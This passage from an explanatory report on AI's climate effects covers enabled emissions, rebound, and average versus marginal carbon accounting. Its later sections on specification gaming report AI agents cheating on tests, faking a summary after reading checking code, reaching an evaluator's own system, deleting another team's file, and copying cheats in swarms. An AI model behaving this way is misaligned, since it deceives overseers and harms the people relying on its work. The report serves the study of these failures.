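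The calculation is much easier for a single system. If the six graphics processors behind Quartz Solar together drew 3 kilowatts around the clock, they would use 26 megawatt-hours a year and add about 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the gas-plant rate, compared with a claimed saving of 300,000 tonnes. Even if that claim were a hundred times too high, the emissions from computing would hardly matter. An energy company that ran 10,000 of the heaviest agent tasks a day would add about 73 tonnes a year, which is still small, but the company would need a real saving to offset it.

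### Enabled emissions

Enabled emissions are extra greenhouse gases released because AI made fossil fuel production cheaper or larger. Companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, place wells and recover more from old fields. Processing a three-dimensional seismic survey used to take a year and can now take about two weeks, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI tools could give the industry access to another 470 billion barrels from existing fields. At roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, burning all of it would release about 190 gigatonnes, equal to five years of the world's energy emissions at the 2025 rate.

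Counting the extra barrels of oil a company produces with AI overstates the emissions that AI adds. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a deal in which Microsoft's AI was to help Exxon Mobil produce 50,000 more barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much oil emits about 7 million tonnes of CO2 a year. But extra oil lowers the price a little, so some rival producers pump less, and only part of the 7 million tonnes is new. Estimating how much is new requires a model of the whole oil market.

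In a paper published in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026, Will Alpine and Holly Alpine, working with researchers from Purdue University and an independent researcher, estimate that AI's combined effect on fossil and renewable energy would add 0.47 to 1.8 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2% to 4.8% of the energy sector's 2024 emissions. The lower figure is about what Mexico emits and the upper one about what Russia emits, according to Grist.

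The team took oil and gas companies' reports of what AI had done for them, along with data and forecasts for renewables, and converted them into "productivity shocks", or percentage improvements in how much each industry produces from the same inputs. They fed these shocks into a computer model of the world economy, in which cheaper production changes prices and therefore what people buy. They then varied AI adoption from none to heavy use and aligned the results with the IEA's projections for 2035.

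*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, a report by the news site Axios, describes an analysis of 64 scenarios. Holly Alpine told Axios that emissions fell only in the scenarios where AI did not improve fossil fuel productivity. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewable energy four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

The size of the fossil fuel industry explains most of this. Suppose the world gets 80 units of energy from fossil fuels and 20 from clean sources, which is close to the real split, and AI raises the output of both by 1%. Fossil fuels gain 0.8 units and clean sources gain 0.2. Even if every new clean unit replaced a fossil one, fossil fuel use would still rise by 0.6 units. Clean output would have to grow by 4% to cancel the fossil gain, or by 5% if a fifth of the new clean energy met extra demand instead of replacing fossil fuels. The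 same percentage increase therefore adds more energy to the larger industry, and fossil fuels' advantage shrinks as clean energy grows.

The direction of the result is easier to accept than its size. The 64 scenarios are runs of one model with different inputs, so their agreement doesn't test the model. Some of the inputs come from companies that have a reason to exaggerate what AI has done for them. Joshi's audit criticised technology firms for relying on such evidence when they claim climate benefits, and a reader who discounts those claims should discount these inputs too.

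The model also leaves out breakthroughs that AI might bring, such as fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the team, told Axios that he did not know how anyone could anticipate and model them. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but it means the results include only the improvements AI makes to existing industries.

The Alpines, who co-wrote the study, left Microsoft at the start of 2024 over its work with oil and gas companies and founded the Enabled Emissions Campaign the same year. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher who was not involved in the study, told Wired that its conclusions seem solid and that it is a credible attempt to answer an unsettled question. The American Petroleum Institute replied that its industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions, but it did not address the carbon dioxide that customers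 release when they burn the extra fuel.

News reports often say that enabled emissions are three to 13 times those of data centres. That ratio compares a result aligned with 2035 to data centres' emissions today. The IEA projects that data centres will emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, and against that figure the ratio would be between 1.3 and 5.

Oil companies have used various kinds of AI for decades, so much of this effect doesn't depend on the newest general-purpose models. It doesn't depend on climate tools either, since a grid operator that buys a solar forecast causes no extra drilling. That operator has no reason to subtract enabled emissions from its own savings. A technology company that sells AI to both the oil and power industries does have reason to subtract them, and so does a government that wants to know AI's overall effect.

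### Direct rebound

Rebound is direct when people use more of the thing that became cheaper. Suppose routing software cuts a haulier's fuel use per delivery by 10%, and lower prices lead customers to order 3% more deliveries. Fuel use falls to 0.90 × 1.03, or 92.7% of what it was, so the extra deliveries cancel 2.7 points of the 10-point saving. If customers ordered 12% more, fuel use would be slightly higher than before. Economists call such an increase Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who saw in the nineteenth century that British industry burned more coal as its engines improved.

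AI itself may be an example of rebound. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, while energy per task was falling about tenfold a year. This implies that the amount of work, measured in tasks of equal difficulty, grew about 15-fold. Some of that growth is rebound, because people use AI more when it gets cheaper, but some would have happened anyway as the models improved. No published figure separates the two.

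Luccioni and colleagues argue that efficiency alone won't reduce AI's total use of resources. But they also note that during the dot-com boom, analysts predicted a surge in computing's energy use that never arrived, partly because data centres became much more efficient. Efficiency can also increase demand by lowering prices, and this rebound can cancel anywhere from almost none of the saving to more than all of it, depending on how strongly demand responds to price.

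In the En-ROADS climate simulator, a fourfold drop in AI's energy intensity, with no new climate policy, makes a negligible difference to warming in 2100, according to MIT Sloan. This is partly because of rebound, where greater efficiency leads to more use, and partly because data centres account for only about 0.1 °C of warming in the simulator.

Even that figure may be rounded up. Climate Interactive projects that data-centre emissions will rise from 0.4 gigatonnes a year now to just over 1.25 in 2100. Emitting 1.25 gigatonnes every year until then would add up to about 93 gigatonnes. That would cause about 0.04 °C of warming, by the usual rule of thumb that 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45 °C.

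Rebound could also reduce the savings in the previous section, as Spencer and Singh warn. A 30% rebound would reduce their potential saving of 13.5 exajoules to about 9.5.

### Rebound through growth

When people save money on one thing, they usually spend it on something else, which can add emissions of its own. This effect is called indirect rebound. John Sterman, who studies complex systems at MIT Sloan, asks executives what they would do with the thousands of dollars a year that an electric car can save. He told Walsh, in *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, that they often mention a family trip to Disney World, which can produce more emissions than the car saves. If AI raises productivity everywhere, the same thing happens across the whole economy, because a richer world buys more of everything that takes energy to make.

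*The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Sterman and Turliuk, 2026) sets out a framework for comparing this effect with AI's benefits, which is now part of the En-ROADS simulator. En-ROADS calculates carbon emissions from energy by multiplying population, output per person, the energy needed per unit of output and the carbon released per unit of energy. With no economic boost from AI and no new climate policy, it projects 3.3 °C of warming in 2100. If AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger, the projection rises to 3.6 °C.

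A 25% boost spread evenly to 2100 is only 0.3% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add around 0.5% a year to world output between 2025 and 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *Economic output gains from AI likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF*. The researchers chose the 25% figure as a test and do not forecast it. Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs* explains that the simulator sets the boost at zero by default because economists disagree widely about its size.

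The IEA looks only as far as 2035 and finds a much smaller effect. It took economic modelling from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI makes the world economy 1.3% to 3.8% larger by then, and ran the extra growth through its own energy models for each major economy. The summary of its report gives the resulting rise in world energy demand as 1% to 4%, but the chapter behind it gives 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The chapter's range is probably the one to use, because the summary's range matches the OECD's figures for economic growth, rounded.

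In this analysis, energy demand grows more slowly than output because AI mostly expands services such as finance and software, mainly in rich countries. In those countries, energy use per person has fallen 15% since the mid-2000s while output per person has risen by a quarter. Even so, at the top of the range, the extra growth would cancel the decline in energy use that the IEA otherwise expects in advanced economies.

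The two analyses differ less than their headline numbers do. If the extra energy is as carbon-intensive as today's, the IEA's range is about 0.35 to 1 gigatonne of carbon dioxide in 2035, or roughly 0.27 gigatonnes for each 1% of extra output. By the rule of thumb above, 0.3 °C of warming corresponds to about 670 gigatonnes over the rest of the century, which averages 9 gigatonnes a year, or 0.36 gigatonnes for each 1% of extra output. The conversion is crude, but most of the gap probably comes from how much growth each team assumes and how long it lasts. En-ROADS also applies the boost to every sector, whereas the OECD concentrates it in services.

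The IEA and Sterman also agree about policy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect energy demand far more than any AI-driven growth. Sterman says that with strong climate policies, the world could still keep warming below 2 °C while AI transforms the economy. The 0.3 °C is the warming from AI-driven growth in a world that does little else about emissions. The same growth would cause less warming with a cleaner energy supply.

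Growth also has benefits that a count of emissions leaves out. The IMF concludes that AI's economic gains are likely to outweigh the cost of the additional emissions. But BusinessWorld describes the comparison as covering emissions from data centres, and based on the figures above, emissions from the growth itself could be as large or larger.

AI might instead make clean energy so cheap that growth does little harm. Sterman tested one version of this in En-ROADS by halving the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, and the climate benefit was negligible. An inventor who claims credit for every megawatt-hour from a cheaper reactor repeats the mistake in Google's rooftop solar estimate, which counted panels people would have installed anyway.

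The nuclear run covers only one technology in a world without new climate policy. Cheap long-duration storage, for example, would help wind and solar instead of competing with them. Climate Interactive itself says AI could cut emissions significantly if it sped up only climate solutions. It expects those benefits to eventually outweigh AI's carbon debt, the amount by which the emissions AI has added so far exceed those it has avoided.

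### What can be compared and what cannot be summed

Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* subtracts the emissions of AI's own infrastructure, which are only part of what AI adds, from the IEA's potential saving of 1.4 gigatonnes and arrives at a net saving of roughly 750 million tonnes. Allianz adds that this outcome is not guaranteed, but the calculation still subtracts a projection of data-centre emissions from a saving that is only potential.

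To offset data centres' 350 million tonnes of emissions, AI would have to deliver a quarter of its potential savings of 1.4 gigatonnes. Offsetting enabled emissions would take at least another third of the potential savings, and at the top of their range, enabled emissions exceed the entire 1.4 gigatonnes.

Spencer and Singh say these effects don't simply combine into one net impact, because they differ in scope and certainty. The estimates also use different measures of energy. The 13.5 exajoules of savings are final energy, the energy that reaches factories, homes and vehicles, while the 6 to 19 exajoules from growth are total energy supply, which includes the heat lost in power stations. The IEA's main scenarios already include data centre demand but neither the savings nor the growth effect, so anyone who adds data centres to those scenarios counts them twice.

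The additions also overlap. A larger economy needs more data centres and burns more oil, so part of the growth effect may already be counted in the other two figures. The table lists the valid comparisons and the figures that should not be added together.

| Effect | Estimate | Kind of figure | Reasonable comparison | Do not add to or subtract from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, IEA | About 350 Mt CO2 in 2035 | Projection | IEA savings: same year and gas | IEA scenarios, which already include it |
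| Enabled emissions, Alpine and colleagues | 0.47–1.8 Gt CO2 a year | Model scenarios aligned with 2035 | Data centres in 2035, roughly | Growth effects, which may overlap |
| Growth by 2035, Spencer and Singh | 6–19 EJ, or about 0.35–1 Gt CO2 at today's carbon intensity | What-if | Data centres in 2035, roughly | IEA energy savings, which use a different measure |
| Growth by 2100, Sterman and Turliuk | 0.3 °C of extra warming | What-if, with a 25% larger economy | Other En-ROADS runs | Any figure for a single year |
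| Savings, IEA | 1.4 Gt CO2 in 2035 | Potential, before rebound | Data centres, to find the share needed to break even | Savings from Stern and colleagues, which overlap on cars |
| Savings, Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 Gt in 2035, all greenhouse gases | Potential, before rebound | Their own estimate of AI's emissions, 0.4–1.6 Gt | Any of the CO2-only figures above |

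## Writing an objective that tracks the real goal

The savings in these comparisons depend on whether the systems installed to cut emissions actually cut them. Each system is built to meet a stated objective, which is nearly always a proxy for the real goal, so it can hit its target and achieve little. A heating controller can meet its energy target by leaving people cold, and a data centre can lower its reported emissions while causing more emissions overall.

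### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Some universities, for instance, have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the ratings.

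Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into mathematics for systems that learn from rewards. (Reward hacking is AI researchers' other name for specification gaming.) A reward is the score a system receives for what it does, and a policy is its rule for choosing actions. If J is the average total reward that a policy earns, a proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" when at least one pair of policies, A and B, satisfies both of these conditions:

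J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Switching from A to B then raises the proxy and lowers what people actually wanted.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If it earns points for both the attic and the bedroom, it never scores higher for a set of rooms the owner likes less, so leaving out the kitchen looks safe.

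The proxy stops being safe if the robot can vary its routine. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, earns an average of 0.6 points on both scales. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the bedroom on half of days earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true scale, so the proxy ranks the worse routine higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can mix its actions freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

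The theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that a system will find it, which is why Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. They also describe earlier experiments by other researchers, who built flawed proxies for nine simulated tasks and saw reward hacking in five. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward at first rises with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A short pilot of a building controller could end before the collapse.

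*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) gives buyers a more practical test. Under its definition, a policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the original policy. For a building, the original policy is the old thermostat schedule, so the test needs the same baseline as a claim about avoided emissions.

### Three faults

Some objectives measure the wrong quantity. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, because the items earned points. Dispatch software that minimises only fuel cost has the same fault if the owner wants lower emissions.

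Other objectives measure something people do want but leave out a constraint. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that covers only some of the things people value can make the true reward arbitrarily low. This happens because the system keeps trading away whatever the proxy omits.

A system can also exploit flaws in the sensor or simulator that computes its score, even when the objective is sound. One robot meant to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look as if it had succeeded. A simulated running robot learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator.

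An objective that tracks the wrong quantity needs a different measure, one that omits a constraint needs a limit, and one that relies on an exploitable sensor needs a better sensor. Adding sensors to a controller that optimises the wrong quantity would only help it optimise that quantity more effectively.

### Average and marginal emissions

The clearest example of a wrong quantity in energy work is the average carbon intensity of electricity, a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Many companies use it to decide when to run flexible computing. In an invented example, a data centre moves 10 megawatt-hours of work from the evening to the night, when the average is lower.

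| Measure | Evening | Night | Effect of moving 10 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 400 g/kWh | 200 g/kWh | 2 tonnes saved |
| Plant that responds | Gas, 400 g/kWh | Coal, 900 g/kWh | 5 tonnes added |

The average emissions rate is low at night because wind and nuclear plants supply much of the power. But they are already producing all they can, so a coal plant has to supply the extra 10 megawatt-hours and emits 9 tonnes. In the evening, a gas plant produces less and emits 4 tonnes less. The company reports a saving of 2 tonnes, although total emissions rose by 5 tonnes. Using the marginal emissions rate would have shown the increase.

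*Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (2021) describes Google's load-shifting system, which planned the next day's computing from forecasts of average carbon intensity. This did not necessarily raise emissions, since average and marginal rates sometimes move together, but Google could not tell from these forecasts whether they did.

The hours with the lowest average carbon intensity are often not the hours with the lowest marginal carbon intensity. *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024) compared the two measures in 65 regions and found very little correlation. In 36 of the regions the correlation was negative, according to Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal*, so the hours that looked cleaner by one measure tended to look dirtier by the other.

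*Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?* (Jiang, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to show that consumers who respond to average carbon intensity can cut demand more when each cut avoids less carbon. The modelled grid has three power plants, and consumers use less electricity when the average intensity is high. When the cheap plants were dirty and the expensive one was clean, the average was about 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Consumers cut demand by a third, but each megawatt-hour saved avoided only about half a tonne. When the cheap plants were the cleaner ones, the average was 0.4 tonnes and consumers cut demand by less than 3%, although each megawatt-hour saved would have avoided a full tonne.

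In *One number per hour is not enough*, Shi and Yan (2026) measured the gap by modelling which of PJM's real fossil-fuelled plants would have responded to a new data centre in every hour of 2025. PJM is the largest American grid operator, and its territory includes the world's biggest cluster of data centres. In January the grid average was 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour, but a 100-megawatt increase in demand would have added 0.65 tonnes for each extra megawatt-hour. A company that used the average to report its emissions would have understated them by 47% to 59%, depending on the month.

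Those percentages may be somewhat high. The model has no transmission lines, and coal is the responding fuel in nearly half of its hours, compared with 21% to 28% of the intervals in PJM's published data. Applying typical emission rates to PJM's January data gives a marginal rate of about 0.5 tonnes, which is lower than Shi and Yan's figure but still well above the average.

Part of the dispute over which rate to use arises because users want to know different things. Electricity Maps, a company that sells carbon data, argues that following marginal rates can increase a customer's carbon footprint. That is true if the footprint is the customer's share of the grid's emissions, as in location-based accounting. But someone who wants less carbon dioxide in the air needs to know how a decision changes emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the main rules for corporate reporting, recommends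 marginal rates for such decisions, according to *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026). The Protocol is revising its rules for reporting electricity emissions and plans to publish the new version in 2028.

The stronger objection is that nobody can measure a marginal rate. *Advanced Models for Hourly Marginal CO2 Emission Factor Estimation* (2024) calls such rates "inherently unobservable", because they describe what would have happened if demand had been different. Wiesner and Kao (2025), in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity*, add that providers estimate them with opaque models and that different modelling choices can give drastically different answers. They quote WattTime, a leading provider, which acknowledges that without ground truth it is hard to tell which models are more accurate. Electricity Maps has stopped supplying marginal rates.

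Wiesner and Kao would rather have grid operators publish the amount of excess power, which would otherwise go to waste. With this figure, unlike a marginal rate, a data centre can see how much power it can use before another plant has to start. The figure would be valuable in Britain, where NESO curtails so much wind, if the data centre is on the same side of the congested lines as the wind farms. It doesn't help a data centre choose between two hours that both lack a surplus.

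Even a perfect marginal rate applies only to small changes. At 9 a.m. on 20 January 2025, an hour that Shi and Yan examined, a coal unit emitting 0.96 tonnes per megawatt-hour would have met extra demand first. It had only 47.5 megawatts to spare, so a gas unit emitting 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour would have supplied the rest of a 100-megawatt increase. The average rate for the whole increase would have been about 0.66 tonnes, which the marginal rate overstated by 45%. For a 50-megawatt increase, the marginal rate was within 10% of the modelled effect in about nine out of ten hours across the year. For a one-gigawatt increase, it was off by more than 10% in 60% to 83% of hours in every month except July.

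Tests of load shifting on simulated grids give mixed results. Shi and Yan cite an earlier study in which only marginal rates lowered emissions, while average-based signals left them almost unchanged or slightly higher. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) also found marginal rates useful, but doubling the movable load multiplied the effect by only 1.7 to 1.8. *LACE-S* (2026) compared a new signal with three existing ones and found that following the existing ones often raised emissions. In its main example, the new signal lowered emissions by just 0.1%.

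Forecast errors add to the problem, because a scheduler must act before it knows the actual rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Decarbonization for Datacenters* (2024) describes cases in which the forecast ranked two days in the wrong order, so moving work between them would have raised emissions by 4.3% to 6.6%.

A marginal rate is good enough for the 10 megawatt-hours in the invented example, and far better than an average rate. A company that wants to move hundreds of megawatts should ask the grid operator to run its dispatch model with and without the move. Multiplying a load that large by a published rate won't give an accurate answer, as *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) warns.

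### A building controller

Heating an office can go wrong in all three ways. In this invented example, the office uses 100 kilowatt-hours a day to stay at 21 °C, and each degree below that saves 6. A controller learns by trial and error, repeating the settings that earn the most reward:

reward = energy saved − weight × (degrees below 21)²

Squaring the shortfall makes two degrees too cold count four times as much as one. The best temperature is 21 − (3 ÷ weight) degrees.

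| Weight | Temperature it learns | Energy saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20.5 °C | 3 kWh |
| 3 | 20 °C | 6 kWh |
| 1 | 18 °C | 18 kWh |
| 0.5 | 15 °C | 36 kWh |

The building and the learning method are the same in every row, so whoever picked the weight decided how cold the staff would be, perhaps without realising it. The shape of the penalty also matters. If the penalty were linear, the controller would keep the temperature at 21 °C for any weight above 6 and turn the heating off for any weight below 6.

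Suppose an installer puts the temperature sensor above a photocopier, where the air is 2 °C warmer than at the desks. With a weight of 3, the controller still aims for a reading of 20 °C, which leaves the desks at 18 °C. The energy savings look better and the recorded discomfort stays the same.

The result is worse if the controller can heat ten equal zones separately and only one has a sensor. If we ignore heat leaking between zones, it can heat the zone with the sensor to 21 °C and switch off the other nine. This saves 90 kilowatt-hours with no penalty, so the reward is 90, compared with only 3 for holding the whole office at 20 °C. The controller can learn this without any concept of cheating, just by trying turning off a radiator far from the sensor and receiving a higher score.

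The reward is missing a constraint on ventilation. Warming outside air takes energy, so closing the vents improves the score but makes the rooms stuffy.

Energy saved can also be the wrong quantity to maximize. Suppose the controller uses 10 kilowatt-hours less during an hour when surplus wind would have supplied them, and 8 more during an hour when a coal plant meets the extra demand. It saves 2 kilowatt-hours overall but adds about 7 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

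The word "saved" also implies a baseline, which people can manipulate. In 2013 a paper mill in Maine agreed to pay a $10 million penalty for its conduct in a program that rewarded customers for using less power than usual. The US energy regulator had accused the mill of running its own generators less while the grid operator was recording its normal use, so that it drew more from the grid and its later reductions looked real. An automatic controller could learn to inflate its baseline in the same way if that baseline were its own energy use in the previous week.

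### Documented failures

Most published examples of specification gaming come from AI laboratories. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them, and separates cases in which a system gamed its reward from those in which it broke an intended constraint. It also lists data-centre optimisation among the successes of learning from rewards. Building managers have little reason to publish their failures, so collections like this one can't show how often real heating or cooling controllers game their objectives.

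In energy and climate work, the better documented failures come from models, such as the load-shifting tests on simulated grids. A system can also learn the wrong behaviour from the simulator it trains in. In Shi and Yan's model, any running plant can serve a data centre anywhere on the grid. That simplification is acceptable for their purpose, but a scheduler trained on such a model could learn to rely on plants whose power would never reach the data centre, such as wind farms behind Britain's congested lines.

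Models that combine the climate and the economy had a similar fault for years. Researchers typically used them to find the cheapest way to reach a temperature goal in 2100. Joeri Rogelj and colleagues pointed out in *Nature* in 2019 that this can favour pathways that delay action, exceed the goal in the middle of the century and then rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide. Such a pathway meets the target because the target only covers the temperature in 2100. Rogelj and colleagues proposed limiting peak warming instead. Ordinary cost minimisation produced this problem without any AI.

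### Objectives for the whole planet

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an extreme case in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a very capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which happens as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. The machine invents a catalyst for a reaction between sea and air that restores the water's chemistry. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

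The objective is missing a constraint. Nobody would think to tell a chemist not to use up the world's oxygen, because the chemist already wants to preserve it. Russell argues that such omissions become more dangerous as machines become more capable, because a more capable machine can find solutions that its users never considered and so never ruled out.

The thought experiment is sound, but it does not estimate how likely such a disaster is. A quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen weighs about 300,000 gigatonnes, several hundred times as much as all the carbon dioxide the oceans have absorbed from human activity. A real project would also need factories, permits and trials, and somebody would probably notice falling oxygen levels long before they became dangerous. The story assumes these checks are missing or the machine gets around them.

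The reliability of such checks depends on how well people understand what a machine proposes and whether it stays within its permissions. Russell would build machines that are uncertain about what people want, which gives them a reason to ask before doing anything drastic, rather than rely on a longer list of prohibitions. A heating controller poses no comparable danger, because it can only open and close valves.

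Solar geoengineering offers a more realistic example of a planetary target. It would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, for instance with particles that aircraft release into the upper atmosphere. Global mean temperature is an obvious target, but many climates have the same mean. Half the Earth's surface lies between 30° north and 30° south. If that half were 1 °C too cold and the rest 1 °C too warm, the mean would be on target.

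The mean also doesn't measure rainfall, and the oceans would keep acidifying because the carbon dioxide would still be there. Climate modellers therefore often add targets for the temperature difference between the two hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. Geoengineering with a flawed target could still leave most places better off than unchecked warming would. But choosing the target also means choosing who gets which climate, and better optimisation can't settle that question.

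### General-purpose agents

Gaming of objectives is much better documented in general-purpose agents than in building controllers. For example, an energy company might ask an agent to improve a forecasting program until it passes a set of tests. The agent could improve the forecasting method, or it could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, put models into eight situations where they could score well by doing something unintended. In one, an agent had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty, and the automatic check covered only the format of the answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and invented a summary. Every model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the situations.

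They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers use to improve reasoning. Gaming rose by 32% to 170%, and the increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others. This suggests that gaming comes partly from training, which developers can change.

The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large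 file that another team was still using.

A low rate on these tests is a good reason to choose one model over another, but it does not guarantee the same rate on a company's own tasks. At 0.8%, an agent running 1,000 similar jobs a month would still cheat in about eight of them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its cybersecurity tests, in which models have to break into simulated systems within set rules. It reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that more capable models did so about as often as less capable ones. In one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation system. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

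Cheating can spread among AI agents working in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round without an example to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still used it. A company running several agents on one problem should therefore delete rejected shortcuts from their shared records as well as marking them as rejected.

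These results apply to agents that write code, use tools or control equipment. A model that only forecasts solar output cannot edit its own test. But its error score is still a proxy for the real goal, as are the scores used to rank candidate materials.

### Remedies and their limits

A hard constraint is a limit that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. The office could require at least 19 °C and a minimum flow of fresh air in every occupied room, and a simple device would enforce both limits regardless of what the learned controller recommends. These limits would prevent the worst outcomes in the example. But they protect only against problems that somebody thought of, and they depend on the sensors, since one above the photocopier can read 19 °C while the desks are at 17 °C.

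Managers can also track several objectives instead of combining them into one score. If the supplier reports energy, emissions, temperature and air quality side by side, a manager can see that a large energy saving came from closed vents. The controller still has to trade these measures off against each other, so somebody has to set the weights. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies to a weighted sum as much as to a single measure.

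People can correct a faulty reward as they discover problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for this and proves that, under its assumptions, optimising the repaired reward will do no worse than a chosen reference policy, which for the office would be the old thermostat schedule. For language-model agents, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness, or allowing it to give up, greatly reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

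An audit measure is one that the system never trains on. In the office, staff could place temperature loggers at randomly chosen desks and move them every month. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that systems can't train on them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) also plants detectable shortcuts in coding tasks to catch agents that use them, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable.

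The measure also has to stay separate from the supplier's tuning and bonus payments, or it becomes another target. Even then, it is still a proxy. For example, researchers who test ways for aircraft to avoid contrails look for contrails in satellite images, because nobody can measure the warming from one flight.

Surprisingly large gains should be reviewed before anyone accepts them. Engineers can estimate the largest plausible saving in advance and inspect anything above it, such as a 90% cut in heating. Before publishing results, AISI's staff read records of what the models did, which is slow but catches cheating that the models' own accounts leave out.

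Some surprising results are correct, so a reviewer should try to reproduce an odd result before rejecting it. When the Go program AlphaGo played its most famous move in 2016, the players watching thought its operator might have made a mistake, as one of its developers recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. Small errors are harder to catch because their results look normal. The misplaced sensor in the office leaves the desks 2 °C colder than the record shows and cuts heating energy by about 12%, a saving that many managers would accept without question.

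## Judging forecasts and discoveries before they are used

Forecasts and newly discovered materials usually reach a buyer with a research score, such as an average temperature error or a calculated stability. Researchers compete on these, so Goodhart's law applies to the scores as much as to a heating controller. A weather model can have the lowest average error and still fail to predict a storm that shuts down a wind farm. A crystal calculated to be stable may be impossible to make, or may be useless in a battery even if it is easy to make.

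### Smoothed forecasts

Developers trained most of the early AI weather models, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to minimise mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. As in the heating example, squaring penalises large misses most, so when a storm's path is uncertain, a model scores best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 30 metres per second to one of two wind farms and 10 to the other, and nobody can tell which farm will get the stronger wind. A forecast that picks one farm is right half the time and otherwise off by 20 at both, so its mean squared error averages 200. A forecast of 20 at both farms is always off by 10, so its error is 100. Training a model to minimise this error favours the second forecast, although it describes weather that cannot happen. Turbines typically reach full power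 at 12 or 13 metres per second and shut down at about 25. A grid operator who trusted the second forecast would expect full output from both farms, when one has stopped and the other is producing about half its maximum.

Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a storm forecast in the wrong place counts as an error both there and where it really was. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the general rule. If real weather varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the outcome, then:

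expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

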